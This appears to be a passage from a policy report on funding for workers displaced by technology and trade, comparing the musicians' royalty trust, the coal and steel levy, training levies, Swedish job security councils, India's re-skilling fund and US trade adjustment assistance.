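Congress disliked that a union could collect money from companies and spend it as its president chose. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act made it illegal for employers to pay money to a union, with exceptions such as jointly run welfare and pension funds. The musicians' fund did not qualify for an exception and had to close.

Petrillo called a second recording strike, which began on 1 January 1948, after the companies declined to look for a lawful way to continue the payments. It ended on 14 December with an agreement to pay the royalty into an independent trust overseen jointly by the union and the industry. Joint oversight was the safeguard the companies had wanted in 1943, when they refused to finance a fund that the union alone controlled, but it took an act of Congress to get it. The trust became the Music Performance Trust Fund, which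 still subsidises free concerts.

The session players had won the royalty by refusing to work, but they received no share of it. The two strikes had kept them out of the studios for more than three years of the decade. In 1951 Petrillo also got television producers to pay the trust 5 percent of a show's budget before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80 percent of those shows were using recorded library music from abroad.

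Record buyers wanted new records by particular performers, so record companies could not easily replace American musicians. Television producers needed only background music, which they could buy elsewhere. The 5 percent charge was also much heavier than the royalty on records, and producers owed it only if they hired live players, so it gave them a reason to use the recordings that the union was trying to discourage.

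In 1958 a group of Los Angeles musicians broke away, formed the Musicians Guild of America and won the right to bargain with producers in the federation's place. Petrillo left office the same year. To bring the rebels back, his successor agreed in 1961 that half the money due to the trust would go to the musicians who had played on the records. Half of a royalty created to compensate musicians who lost work to recordings now became extra pay for those who made them. The session players could justify this, since their playing earned the money, but it left less for the displaced musicians.

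### A levy on every ton of coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community raised its money without a strike. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands created it by treaty in 1951 to remove tariffs and subsidies in the two industries. They gave this task to a new body, the High Authority, which later became part of the European Commission. Free trade was likely to close the less efficient mines and mills. The ECSC High Authority's *Septième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1959) argues that protecting workers from the costs of change was an economic necessity as well as a matter of justice, because workers would not otherwise wholeheartedly consent to the change.

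The *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) allowed the High Authority to charge an annual levy on the average value of each product. The rate could not exceed 1 percent unless two-thirds of the Council, which represented the governments, approved a higher one. It was close to 1 percent in the first years and had fallen to 0.25 percent by 1993. At that rate, a steelmaker with output worth 100 million a year paid 250,000, whether or not it had dismissed anyone.

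A growing firm therefore helped to pay for the workers of a shrinking one, and the money was still available if the shrinking firm went bankrupt. The levy shared the cost among the firms that used mining and steelmaking machinery, but did not reach the companies that made it.

Article 56 set out when workers displaced by technology could benefit:

1. New processes or equipment, introduced in line with the High Authority's general objectives, had to cause an exceptionally large fall in the need for labour.
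2. The fall had to make it particularly difficult to find the redundant workers new jobs in at least one area.
3. The government concerned had to apply. Workers and employers could not.
4. The High Authority had to consult a committee on which producers, workers, and consumers and dealers had equal numbers.
5. It then had to contribute to the workers' allowances while they looked for work, their moving costs and their retraining, provided that the state paid at least as much. The Council could waive the state's share by a two-thirds majority.

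The High Authority could also lend money to new businesses that would employ the redundant workers.

### The clause for new technology, and how little it did

Almost none of the aid went out under this clause. In the early years the High Authority relied instead on paragraph 23 of a separate convention on the transition to the common market, which covered job losses that the common market caused (Rees and Thomas, 1988, *Study of the European Communities' Re-adaptation Aids in the Coal and Steel Industries*). Paragraph 23 expired in 1960, when coal was losing customers to oil. The governments then added a second paragraph to Article 56 for workers whose firms had to close, shrink or change because of fundamental changes in the market.

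| Rule | Cause of the job losses | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 23 of the transitional convention | Creation of the common market | The basis of aid until 1960 |
| Article 56, second paragraph, added in 1960 | Other fundamental changes in the market for coal or steel | By far the largest share of later aid |
| Article 56, first paragraph, in the treaty from the start | New processes or equipment | Only from 1988, only in coal, and on a very small scale |

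The last row comes from the European Commission's *1993 Report on the Activities of European Coal and Steel Community Readaptation Aid* (1994), which calls this kind of aid "very limited" and gives no count of cases. By then, the technology clause had been in the treaty for more than forty years.

Governments probably ignored the technology clause because they could get the same money more easily under the market clause. The technology clause required a government to show that machines had caused an exceptionally large loss of jobs and that the people affected would struggle to find other work, while the market clause required it to show only that a firm was closing or cutting back because demand had changed. New machinery was also raising the output of each miner in these years, so some of the people who received aid under the market clause had probably lost their jobs partly to machines,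 though nobody had to work out how much machines had contributed.

The levy's history is a poor precedent for programmes that cover only job losses caused by technology. Governments applying to a fund that covered several causes of job loss almost never chose the one that required proof that machines had caused the losses.

### What the workers received

Communauté européenne's *The High Authority has enabled 110 000 workers to be retrained* (March 1960) reported that over the first seven years the High Authority had committed $42.5 million for about 110,000 workers at 127 firms, and that the workers' governments had paid at least as much. Because paragraph 23 was still in force, these totals cover aid for losses linked to the common market and include no aid under the technology clause.

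| Industry and country | Workers covered | High Authority's share | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, West Germany | 54,265 | $16.9 million | $310 |
| Coal, Belgium | 25,650 | $11.1 million | $430 |
| Coal, France | 6,654 | $1.5 million | $230 |
| Coal, Italy | 5,285 | $2.2 million | $420 |
| Steel, Italy | 13,650 | $9.7 million | $710 |
| Steel, West Germany | 3,426 | $0.8 million | $230 |
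| Steel, other countries | 650 | $0.2 million | $310 |

The bulletin's title is an overstatement. The 110,000 figure is the number of workers covered by the governments' requests, and retraining was a minor part of the help. The two most important benefits before 1967 were allowances for people between jobs and supplements for people whose new jobs paid less.

The European Community's information service described the terms in *Agricultural Agreement Called "A New Treaty of Rome"* (1962), a bulletin mostly about farming. A worker without a job received 90 to 100 percent of previous earnings for the first four months, then a lower allowance, for up to a year in all. A worker who took a lower-paid job received the difference in pay for up to a year. Workers paid nothing for moving or training.

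On those terms, a claims handler who had earned $60,000 a year would receive $18,000 to $20,000 for the first four months without work. If the handler immediately took a job at $45,000, the fund and the government would together add $15,000 over the first year and nothing afterwards. That would have suited a miner in the early 1960s who soon found work at similar pay, but it would have done much less for workers like the long-serving ones in Pennsylvania, whose losses went on for years.

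Unlike the musicians' union, the High Authority could direct its money to people who had lost particular jobs, because each request named a mine or mill and the firm knew who had worked there. Between 1960 and 1965 the aid reached 56,500 workers, according to Communauté européenne's *Readaptation contributes to the redeployment of 56 500 workers* (1965). It reached 86.5 percent of the redundant coal miners in France and 82 percent in Belgium, but no more than half of the redundant workers in Germany. Some of those left out did not need help because they had quickly found work in a booming economy.

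### Who really paid, and what it achieved

Producers paid a smaller share of the cost than the treaty's rule of equal contributions suggests. The Community paid governments rather than individual workers, and the governments ran their own schemes, as the energy minister John Moore told the British Parliament (Hansard 1981). Ceilings and eligibility rules held down the Community's contribution. Rees and Thomas found that in some years after 1979 it covered only about a tenth of the cost of the coal schemes in Belgium, Germany and Britain, though at least 40 percent for steel. By 1991 the average across all measures was 13 percent. Taxpayers and the dismissing firms paid most of the rest.

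The Community's money still affected what governments did. Rees and Thomas found some evidence that it had led Germany and Britain to set up schemes of their own in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Commission reported that a steady fall in the Community's contribution was a key factor when Britain abolished its special scheme for steelworkers. The evaluators had warned in 1988 that governments were very unlikely to replace the money if the Community withdrew it.

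Their main finding was that the aid had made it much easier to close mines and mills, even though serious conflicts broke out in several countries. They admitted that acceptance of closures is hard to measure, and the Commission had paid for their study. Training and mobility allowances seemed to have done relatively little to help workers find new jobs, which they attributed largely to the great rise in unemployment. Armour's retraining scheme in Oklahoma City had met the same obstacle on a much smaller scale.

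As jobs became scarcer, the money increasingly helped people stop working. Starting in the 1970s, allowances that had supported miners between jobs became early pensions in practice. From the mid-1960s, the rules also let an older worker whose job was safe leave with aid so that a younger colleague who was losing theirs could take it. This protected younger workers well, but did so by shrinking the workforce.

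Between 1980 and 1993 the Community committed more than 3 billion ECU, the forerunner of the euro, for some 800,000 workers, or about 3,750 ECU each. The money came from industries whose sales were often falling. By 1993 the levy supplied only about a fifth of the Community's budget. Much of the rest came from its lending business, which it had built with the levies of earlier decades.

Critics objected to coal and steel workers getting better treatment than people who lost jobs in other industries. The Commission answered that the coal and steel industries had paid for it. Enrico Gibellieri, a steelworkers' representative who chaired the Community's consultative committee at the end, writes in *Social policy instruments in the Treaty establishing the ECSC* that employers and unions had far more real power over the budget than they did under the general European treaties, because the companies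 financed it directly.

The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty had a term of fifty years, and in the early 1990s the member governments decided not to renew it. It expired in July 2002, ending the legal basis for the levy. The Community's remaining assets went into a fund for research on coal and steel.

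## Training levies and employer-funded job transition

The coal and steel levy charged two industries and helped only their workers. Other schemes charge employers in general and follow three designs. A training levy is a payroll charge that funds courses, mostly for people who still have jobs. A transition fund also collects a share of payroll, but spends it on workers dismissed for lack of work. Employers pay a dismissal charge only when they dismiss somebody.

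### Why governments charge employers for training

Governments introduced training levies to stop firms from hiring away workers whom other firms had trained, not to help displaced workers. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and makes a worker worth $12,000 more to any employer in the trade. If half the trainees then leave for a rival, the training firm recovers an average of $6,000 per trainee, so it doesn't train anyone. A levy on the whole trade can finance a grant of $5,000 per trainee. The firm then gets back $11,000 and has a reason to train, while rivals that only poach pay the levy and receive no grants.

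The grant does much less for a worker whose job is about to disappear. An insurer that plans to dismiss a claims handler gains nothing from training them, so with the same grant it would still lose $5,000 on the course. Even a levy that works as intended will mostly pay to train workers whom employers plan to keep.

### Levies in Britain, France and Singapore

Britain's Industrial Training Act of 1964 let the government set up a training board for each industry. The boards collected a payroll levy and paid grants to firms whose training met their standards. The rate varied by industry, and the engineering board charged 2.5 percent. Firms with their own training departments were best placed to claim the grants. Small firms complained that they paid for courses they had no time to use. In 1973 Parliament let the boards exempt firms that already trained enough, and generally capped the levy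 at 1 percent. The government abolished most of the boards in the early 1980s, though the construction board still charges a levy.

Britain tried again in April 2017 with the Apprenticeship Levy, which takes 0.5 percent of an employer's payroll above £3 million. Most employers are too small to pay it. In England the money goes into an online account, and the employer can spend it on apprentices' training but not on their wages. Under the original rules, the government took back any money not spent within two years.

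A 1971 French law required employers with at least ten staff to spend 0.8 percent of payroll on training or pay the difference. Parliament had raised the minimum to 1.5 percent by the 1990s, but by then firms were spending about 3 percent on average, so the law can't have constrained the firms that trained most. Legislators dropped the spending rule in 2014. Firms now contribute 1 percent of payroll, or 0.55 percent if they have fewer than 11 staff. Part of this money funds personal training accounts, which grow by €500 a year for most workers, up to €5,000. Workers keep their accounts after a dismissal, which is unusual for a scheme funded by a training levy.

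Singapore charges employers 0.25 percent of each worker's monthly pay, up to S$11.25 a month. The money goes into the Skills Development Fund, which subsidises employers that send staff on approved courses. When the levy began in 1979, it applied only to low-paid workers' wages, because the government wanted firms to rely less on cheap labour.

### How much of the training is new

A firm can claim a grant for a course it would have paid for anyway. Counting courses or trainees will not show how often this happens, so researchers have to compare firms or workers that could get a subsidy with similar ones that could not. The best of these comparisons study tax breaks and direct subsidies, which give firms the same incentive as levy grants.

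In 1998 the Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that workers just over 40 received 15 to 20 percent more training than workers just under 40, but mainly because employers had delayed workers' training until they turned 40. From 2002, the government offered employers in some areas of England subsidised training for low-qualified staff. Laura Abramovsky and colleagues compared these areas with others and found no statistically significant effect on how many people trained.

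The Apprenticeship Levy seems to have had the same problem. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that some employers were replacing accountancy graduate schemes and management courses with apprenticeships, so the levy was paying for training that already existed. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to about 376,000 a year later. The levy was not the only cause, since the government had also raised the required hours of training and made smaller firms pay part of the cost.

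Levy money also tends to go to people who already have the most training. In England, starts on apprenticeships above the level of school-leaving exams roughly quadrupled between 2015–16 and 2022–23, while starts by people under 19 fell by about two-fifths. French surveys have repeatedly found that managers and engineers get training about twice as often as manual workers. Employers have good reasons for this, since well-educated employees may learn faster and be more likely to stay. But workers with little schooling who are used to one employer's way of working, like those Armour dismissed in Oklahoma City, are the least likely to get levy-funded training before they lose their jobs.

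### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish white-collar unions thought the government's retraining schemes did not suit salaried staff. In 1974 they and the employers' confederation agreed that employers would pay a percentage of their white-collar payroll into a jointly run foundation, now called TRR. According to *Council for Redundancy Support and Advice under debate* (1997), an article from the EU research agency Eurofound, TRR at first also paid struggling firms to train their workers before any layoffs. These subsidies distorted competition, and a 1994 agreement limited the help for companies to advice.

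Swedish law protects workers by seniority, so the last hired are the first dismissed. Unions could agree to exceptions, but employers complained that they were paying twice, once to the foundation and again in the extra benefits that local unions demanded for each exception. In exchange for the foundation, the unions pledged in the 1994 agreement to accept exceptions when a firm needed them to stay competitive. TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, from the body that represents unions at the OECD, concludes that the councils build on dismissal protection rather than replace it. An American employer that can dismiss workers at will would have less reason to pay for a council.

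Other groups of workers copied the model, including blue-collar workers, whose council, TSL, dates from 2004. By 2018 such agreements covered about 60 percent of the labour force. *Between Jobs* (Walter, Bergström and colleagues, 2015) found that the system seemed to be unique internationally, although other European countries were developing similar ones.

Employers have usually paid around 0.3 percent of payroll. *Avgifter och premier för år 2026* (2026), a circular from the food industry employers' association Livsmedelsföretagen, lists somewhat higher rates for 2026. TRR charges 0.40 percent, and TSL charges 0.34 percent, but only on pay up to 37,000 kronor a month. Firms that sign a union agreement without joining the employers' confederation pay about twice as much. TUAC notes that the contribution reduces the room for wage increases, so workers probably bear part of the cost through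 lower pay.

### What a dismissed worker receives

Blue-collar workers qualify for TSL's help after a year with one or more employers in the scheme, whether or not they belong to the union. The employer and the union apply together, or the union applies alone if the employer is bankrupt. Each worker then gets a personal coach, who helps to identify suitable jobs, write applications and practise interviews. Some workers also get a short course, such as one for a forklift licence. Andersson (2018), in *Early counselling of displaced workers*, reports that more than 85 percent of the workers she studied started counselling before their last day at work.

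The help is fairly limited, with the median worker in a 2013 survey meeting the coach three times. TSL buys the coaching from outside firms. For most of 2006–2012, it paid them 22,000 kronor (about $2,500) per worker, however long the coaching lasted. A flat fee makes the workers who need the least coaching the most profitable, although TSL also judged the firms by how many people found jobs within a year.

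In the 1990s, white-collar workers could also have their unemployment benefit topped up to 75 percent of their former pay for up to two years if they were 40 or over, had five years' service and were still without a job when their notice period ended. TRR's fee still covers a payment of this kind (Avtalat's *2026 Arbetsgivare med kollektivavtal* (2025)). The 1990s terms would have guaranteed the claims handler earning $60,000 an income of $45,000 a year for up to two years, compared with about four months of near-full pay from the coal and steel fund.

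A standing fund can also help when many employers fail at once. Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022) records that applications to TRR doubled in the spring of 2020. In the northern town of Skellefteå, where the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt, 210 residents began receiving transition support in 2023. In the first half of 2025, 2,104 did, nearly 5 percent of the town's working-age population.

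### Public money since 2022

In October 2022 Sweden began to pay for part of the system from taxes, under a reform that also relaxed some dismissal rules. The state refunds employers up to 0.15 percent of payroll, which is more than a third of TRR's fee and almost half of TSL's. It also set up a public council for people whose employers have no union agreement. Kammarkollegiet, the agency in charge, reports in *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet* that about 111,000 people began transition support in the first three years. Another 21,000 people with jobs received advice on developing their skills. People born abroad were underrepresented in this second group, much as less-educated workers are under a training levy.

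The reform's largest benefit is a grant for adult students. It covers 80 percent of pay, up to 5,275 kronor a week, according to Seim and Fredriksson (2024). Applicants must be between 27 and 62 and have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years. They can study full-time for up to 44 weeks (Omställningsfonden, *Längtan efter livslångt lärande*, 2023). The grant can therefore reach about 232,000 kronor, more than ten times what TSL used to pay for coaching. But because of the cap, someone earning 37,000 kronor a month gets only about 62 percent of their pay.

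The councils advise on whether a course would strengthen the applicant's position, and the state student-aid agency, CSN, decides. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, describes a dispute over what "strengthen" means. CSN required an improvement on the applicant's current position, while unions and employers wanted to leave the choice to the individual. Decisions also took so long at first that the grant had less effect than planned. *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024) argues that the grant should mainly go to people who can't finance their training through ordinary student aid. The age and work rules give displaced workers no priority, so people with secure jobs can apply on the same terms.

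### Do the councils get people back to work?

TRR reported that 88 percent of the laid-off workers it helped in 2016 had found new jobs, though that was a good year for finding work and the workers were white-collar staff. The government's figures, which cover nearly all the councils, are lower. Of the people who began support in the first quarter of 2024, 38 percent left it with a permanent job, 14 percent with a fixed-term job and 2 percent with a job of unknown type. Another 7 percent went on to study and 3 percent started a business. About 22 percent were still receiving support after a year, and the councils did not know what had happened to 10 percent.

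About half of those dismissed for lack of work never became unemployed, but that half includes people who retired or fell ill, not only people who went straight into new jobs. These figures also don't measure what the councils achieved. The chance of leaving the programme was about 6 percent in the first week and then 2 to 2.5 percent in most later weeks. Kammarkollegiet suggests that some of the early leavers would have managed without help, and it calls its whole analysis descriptive.

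Andersson's study was the first to estimate the effect of TSL's help. She compared blue-collar workers who had just passed the one-year threshold for that help with those who had just missed it. All of them had lost their jobs in layoffs of five or more people between 2006 and 2012. Passing the threshold raised the chance of getting a coach by 35 percentage points. The main estimates are based on about 2,450 workers.

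Coaching had no detectable effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or how much they earned, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The estimated chance of becoming unemployed rose by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The estimated chance that the next job lasted at least 18 months rose by 42.5 points. However, workers just above the threshold also seem to have had longer notice, which Cederlöf and colleagues found improves the next job. Andersson repeated the test at two years' service, where the right to a coach does not change, and found no such effect. But by one of her two measures the difference in notice was also much smaller there, so notice may explain some of the gain.

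The study's participants were 32 on average and had found their last job only about a year earlier. They were probably better at job hunting than someone who had spent 25 years in one factory, and may have needed the coach less. *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), from the Swedish research institute SNS, finds that older, less-educated manufacturing workers in rural areas usually lose most from layoffs, especially large ones. It recommends directing help to them, ideally as soon as they receive notice. The councils step in that early, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they help these workers.

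The councils help anyone dismissed for lack of work, whether the cause is new technology or a lost customer, so a worker does not have to prove that technology caused the dismissal. TRR's *AI:s påverkan på uppsägningar av tjänstemän under 2023–2025* (2026) looked for effects of AI in data on about 50,000 dismissed white-collar workers. The share from the occupations most exposed to AI was 60 percent in 2023 and 58 percent in 2025, and these workers found new jobs about as quickly as the others. TRR's advisers nevertheless met medical secretaries whose employers had cut staff after adopting AI record systems, and customer service staff who had worked alongside an AI system that gradually took over their tasks.

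### India's re-skilling fund

India's Industrial Relations Code of 2020 provided for a fund to retrain workers whom employers dismiss. The government set it up on 8 May 2026, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026). The fund covers "retrenchment", which the law defines as dismissal other than as a punishment, excluding the end of a fixed-term contract. Employers can therefore let fixed-term workers go when their contracts end without paying into the fund.

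Rule 37 of the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Within ten days of the dismissal, the employer pays 15 days' wages, at the worker's last rate, into a government account. It also sends the worker's name and bank details.
2. Within 45 days of the dismissal, the labour office transfers the same amount to the worker's own bank account.

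If an employer dismisses someone on 1 June, it must pay by 11 June and the worker should have the money by 16 July. A worker on 20,000 rupees a month would receive about 10,000. This is in addition to the ordinary retrenchment compensation of 15 days' pay for each year of service.

These rules cover railways, banks, mines, companies owned by the central government, and some territories. State governments make the rules for most other employers, as the non-profit PRS Legislative Research explains.

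Under the Indian fund's rules, the money is "for his re-skilling", but the worker doesn't have to take a course or show how he spent it. A worker who has gone six weeks without wages is likely to spend half a month's pay on rent and food. Even one who wants to train needs money to live on during the course, which is why the Swedish study grant exists. In practice, the Indian fund makes small severance payments through a government account.

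Giving workers cash has some advantages over sending them on a bad course like Armour's in Oklahoma City, and it means Indian officials don't have to judge which courses are worthwhile. Still, *Insatser som leder till jobb*, a review by Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, finds that most evaluations show benefits for people who take labour-market training. Workers who could gain from a suitable course will often not get one from the Indian fund.

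The fund also has no reserve for workers whose employers don't pay. The Code allows money from other sources, but the 2026 rules provide only for the employer's payment, all of which goes to the dismissed worker. A bankrupt firm's workers may therefore get nothing from the fund, whereas Northvolt's workers could still get coaching.

### What a firm of 1,000 would pay

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 staff, each earning $60,000, and dismisses 100 of them at the end of the year because of its new software. Its payroll falls from $60 million to $54 million. The table applies each country's rates to the insurer, using rounded exchange rates for the British allowance and the Singapore cap.

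| Scheme | Paid in the year of the dismissals | Paid in the next year | What the 100 workers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1 percent of payroll | $600,000 | $540,000 | Whatever is in their personal training accounts |
| Britain, 0.5 percent above the allowance | About $280,000 | About $250,000 | Nothing, unless a new employer takes them on as apprentices |
| Singapore, capped amount per worker | About $100,000 | About $90,000 | Nothing directly, since the grants go to employers |
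| Sweden, 0.40 percent of payroll | $240,000, or $150,000 after the full state refund | $216,000, or $135,000 after the refund | Coaching, sometimes a course, and for some an income top-up |
| India, 15 days' wages per dismissal | About $247,000 | Nothing | About $2,470 each in cash |

The Indian charge is about as much as one year's Swedish contribution before the refund. But the insurer pays the Indian charge only once and the Swedish contribution every year, even when it dismisses no one. Over ten years with no further changes in staff, it would pay Sweden's council about $1.4 million after refunds.

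The Indian charge is about 4 percent of the $6 million the insurer saves in wages in the first year, so it is unlikely to change the decision to buy the software. Because the worker gets the money back, the charge works like severance pay, and employers may be able to pass the cost on to new recruits, as Lazear described.

Under the Swedish scheme, other employers would help to pay for the insurer's layoffs. Coaching 100 people at the old TSL price of $2,500 each would cost $250,000, more than the insurer would contribute that year after its refund. The fee also falls as the insurer employs fewer people, so if software replaced half its staff, its contribution would halve just when more people needed the fund. The coal miners' royalty avoided this problem because it was charged per ton of coal.

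## Government aid for workers displaced by trade

Trade adjustment assistance, the largest American retraining programme for displaced workers, gave income support, training and wage insurance to people who had lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. It began in 1962 and stopped accepting new workers in July 2022. Federal taxpayers covered the cost, and employers paid nothing towards it, even if they had moved a factory to Mexico. Companies hurt by imports could get federal aid of their own.

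### Why the state took on the cost

A government that decides to cut tariffs knows that some domestic producers will lose by it. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, made this argument in 1953 as a member of a federal commission on trade policy. He proposed temporary aid for workers, companies and towns, because "unemployment caused by government action" should particularly concern the government. The commission rejected the plan as too narrow because it would help only people hurt by lower tariffs, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (Hornbeck and Rover, 2011).

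Senator John F. Kennedy proposed a similar plan in a 1954 bill, but Congress did not act on it. As president he got it into the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which gave him unusually wide powers to cut tariffs. The aid was the most disputed part of the bill. Many Republicans and some conservative Democrats objected to special treatment for workers hurt by tariff cuts. But the aid won over unions that might otherwise have demanded protection from imports.

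Supporters also argued that the aid would get people back to work sooner, and that the whole country should share the cost of a policy that benefited it. Critics replied that payments might discourage workers from moving or taking lower-paid jobs. They also asked why a worker who lost a job to a factory in the next state should get less than one who lost a job to a factory abroad. The two workers' losses are the same, so the difference cannot be justified as fair, though it can be defended on political grounds because Congress was not asking the first worker's union to support anything.

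Unions got very little from the bargain at first. Between 1963 and 1969 the government turned down every petition for aid, six from groups of workers and 12 from industries, because the petitioners could not prove that a tariff cut was the main cause of their losses. By 1972 the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, had rejected both the programme and freer trade. Congress then improved the aid, which for the next forty years was usually most generous when a president wanted a trade law.

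| Year | What was at stake | What happened to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Power to cut tariffs, especially with Western Europe | The programme began |
| 1974 | Authority for a new round of trade talks | An easier test, higher benefits, and decisions by the Labor Department within 60 days |
| 1981 | Smaller federal budgets, after mass layoffs in the car industry raised the programme's cost | Congress cut $2.6 billion |
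| 1993 | Free trade with Canada and Mexico | A separate programme for workers hurt by that trade |
| 2002 | Authority to negotiate new agreements | Wage insurance, a tax credit for health insurance, and aid for workers at affected suppliers |
| 2011 | Agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea | Service workers, first covered in 2009, became eligible again |
| 2015 | Renewed authority to negotiate | An extension to 2021, followed by a year of reduced aid and then closure |

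### From petition to payment

Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the programme in its last full form. A worker reached it through a group:

1. Laid-off workers, or people threatened with a layoff, sent a petition to the Labor Department. Their union, their employer or a state agency could also file one.
2. The department investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. If it had, the department certified the whole group.
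3. The state got a list of names from the employer and invited the workers to apply. Certification usually covered anyone laid off between one year before the petition and two years after the decision.
4. Each worker then chose among the benefits. The state paid for a course, and for people in training it continued weekly payments at the level of their unemployment benefit after that benefit ran out. The two together could last 130 weeks.
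5. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance instead. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in all.

Suppose the insurer had moved its claims work to India in 2019 instead of buying software. Unemployment benefits in California would have paid the claims handler at most $11,700 over 26 weeks. Enrolling in a long course could have raised the total to $58,500 over two and a half years, and the government would also have paid for the course.

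A handler over 50 whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 in a new job could have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second, reaching the $10,000 limit. That would have covered a third of the $30,000 in wages lost over the two years, compared with half under the coal and steel fund's terms. A handler replaced by software would have qualified for neither of the American benefits.

In fiscal year 2021, about half of participants received training and 11 percent collected wage insurance. Many eligible workers never took up the aid. In an earlier period that evaluators studied closely, only about half of eligible workers received a substantial benefit.

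### Closed to new workers since 2022

The 2015 law scheduled the programme to shut down in stages. In July 2021 it stopped accepting service workers and most workers whose jobs had moved to countries without an American free trade agreement, such as China. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) estimates that the first change made more than 40,000 workers ineligible and the second about 23,000. A year later the department had to stop investigating petitions.

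Even some workers the department had already approved got nothing because they still had their jobs on the closing date, including about 1,925 employees of the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee. Others kept applying after the programme closed. By 3 March 2025 the department held 1,147 petitions that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers, though some of those groups would not have qualified.

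In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor was still telling applicants that it could not accept new petitions "until further notice". The program's remaining work is mostly administration. Workers certified before the program stopped accepting petitions keep a lifetime right to training, so every state must be ready to serve them. They include 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016. According to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it gave states $14.4 million in the 2025 fiscal year, including $23,300 for wage insurance. It asked for $28.8 million for 2027, compared with the $790 million that Congress provided for 2017.

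Several bills would reopen the programme or replace parts of it. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* (Legiplex, 2025), a Senate bill from April 2025, would extend it to the end of 2031. The *TAA Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed in March 2026 by Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, would restore the rules of June 2021 and repeal the cutback. Neither had reopened the programme by September. That autumn, Senate Democrats proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), an unemployment insurance bill that includes a "transition wage" for people who retrain.

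The aid probably lapsed because its supporters could no longer offer votes for tariff cuts in exchange for it. The president's authority to put trade agreements to a quick vote in Congress ran out in July 2021, and by then both parties had grown wary of new agreements.

### An evaluation that found losses

The Labor Department paid for a large evaluation of the programme as it worked under the 2002 law. Every eligible worker had a right to aid, so researchers could not assign it at random. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead compared participants with people who were not eligible. Both groups had worked in manufacturing in the same areas, lost their jobs at about the same time, mostly in 2005 or 2006, and claimed unemployment benefit. The researchers matched them on age, education, health, past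 pay, length of service and other traits, and followed them for four years.

Participants got much more training than nonparticipants. About 66 percent took a course, compared with 27 percent of nonparticipants, and they spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with six. By the end, 51 percent had earned a credential, compared with 21 percent.

In the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, although they worked almost as many weeks. Among those who had trained for an occupation and had a job that year, only 37 percent were working in that occupation. Older participants did worst, with lower employment and earnings throughout the four years.

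The gap in fourth-year earnings disappeared when the researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefit. They treat this result and the one from the main comparison group as limits on the true effect. In *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) calculate that, to break even, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 more than the people who had used up their benefit.

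Overall, the aid's costs exceeded its benefits, unless it had made free trade easier to enact. The evaluators say that even a modest contribution to enacting free trade would have justified the aid. This is the political argument of 1962 in cost-benefit terms, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe which trade laws would have failed without the aid.

### Lenient and strict investigators

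In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) found that the Labor Department assigned petitions for aid to investigators almost at random. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of getting aid depending on who handled their case.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 percent of petitions and a strict one approves 50 percent, and workers in the lenient investigator's cases earn an average of $10,000 more over ten years. If the cases were alike and the investigator affected workers in no other way, the extra approvals must account for the difference. Only 20 in every 100 workers got aid because their investigator was lenient, so their average gain was $10,000 ÷ 0.2, or $50,000.

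Hyman applied this method to about 300,000 workers, using census records of their jobs and pay. Those who took the aid gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In places with high unemployment, the aid also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

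The advantage then disappeared, and by the tenth year both groups earned the same. Hyman suggests that the skills went out of date, partly because most of the courses were short and vocational. After accounting for spending on training and income support and for the earnings workers lost during courses, Hyman puts the return at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, and regards this as a low estimate.

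### Why the two studies disagree

The evaluators could match workers only on traits they could observe. About half of eligible workers took no substantial benefit, and the rest may have been the ones who expected to have trouble finding work. Someone with a cousin hiring at another plant would not sign up for a two-year course, and data on age and past pay would not show that difference. This selection would make the programme look less effective than it was. Hyman's comparison avoids the problem because the investigator's habits were unrelated to workers' prospects.

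Timing also put participants in the 2012 evaluation at a disadvantage. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession began at the end of 2007, while many people in the comparison group had found jobs before it. The evaluation also covered only four years. Training lowers earnings at first and raises them later, so a four-year study includes all of the loss but only some of the gain.

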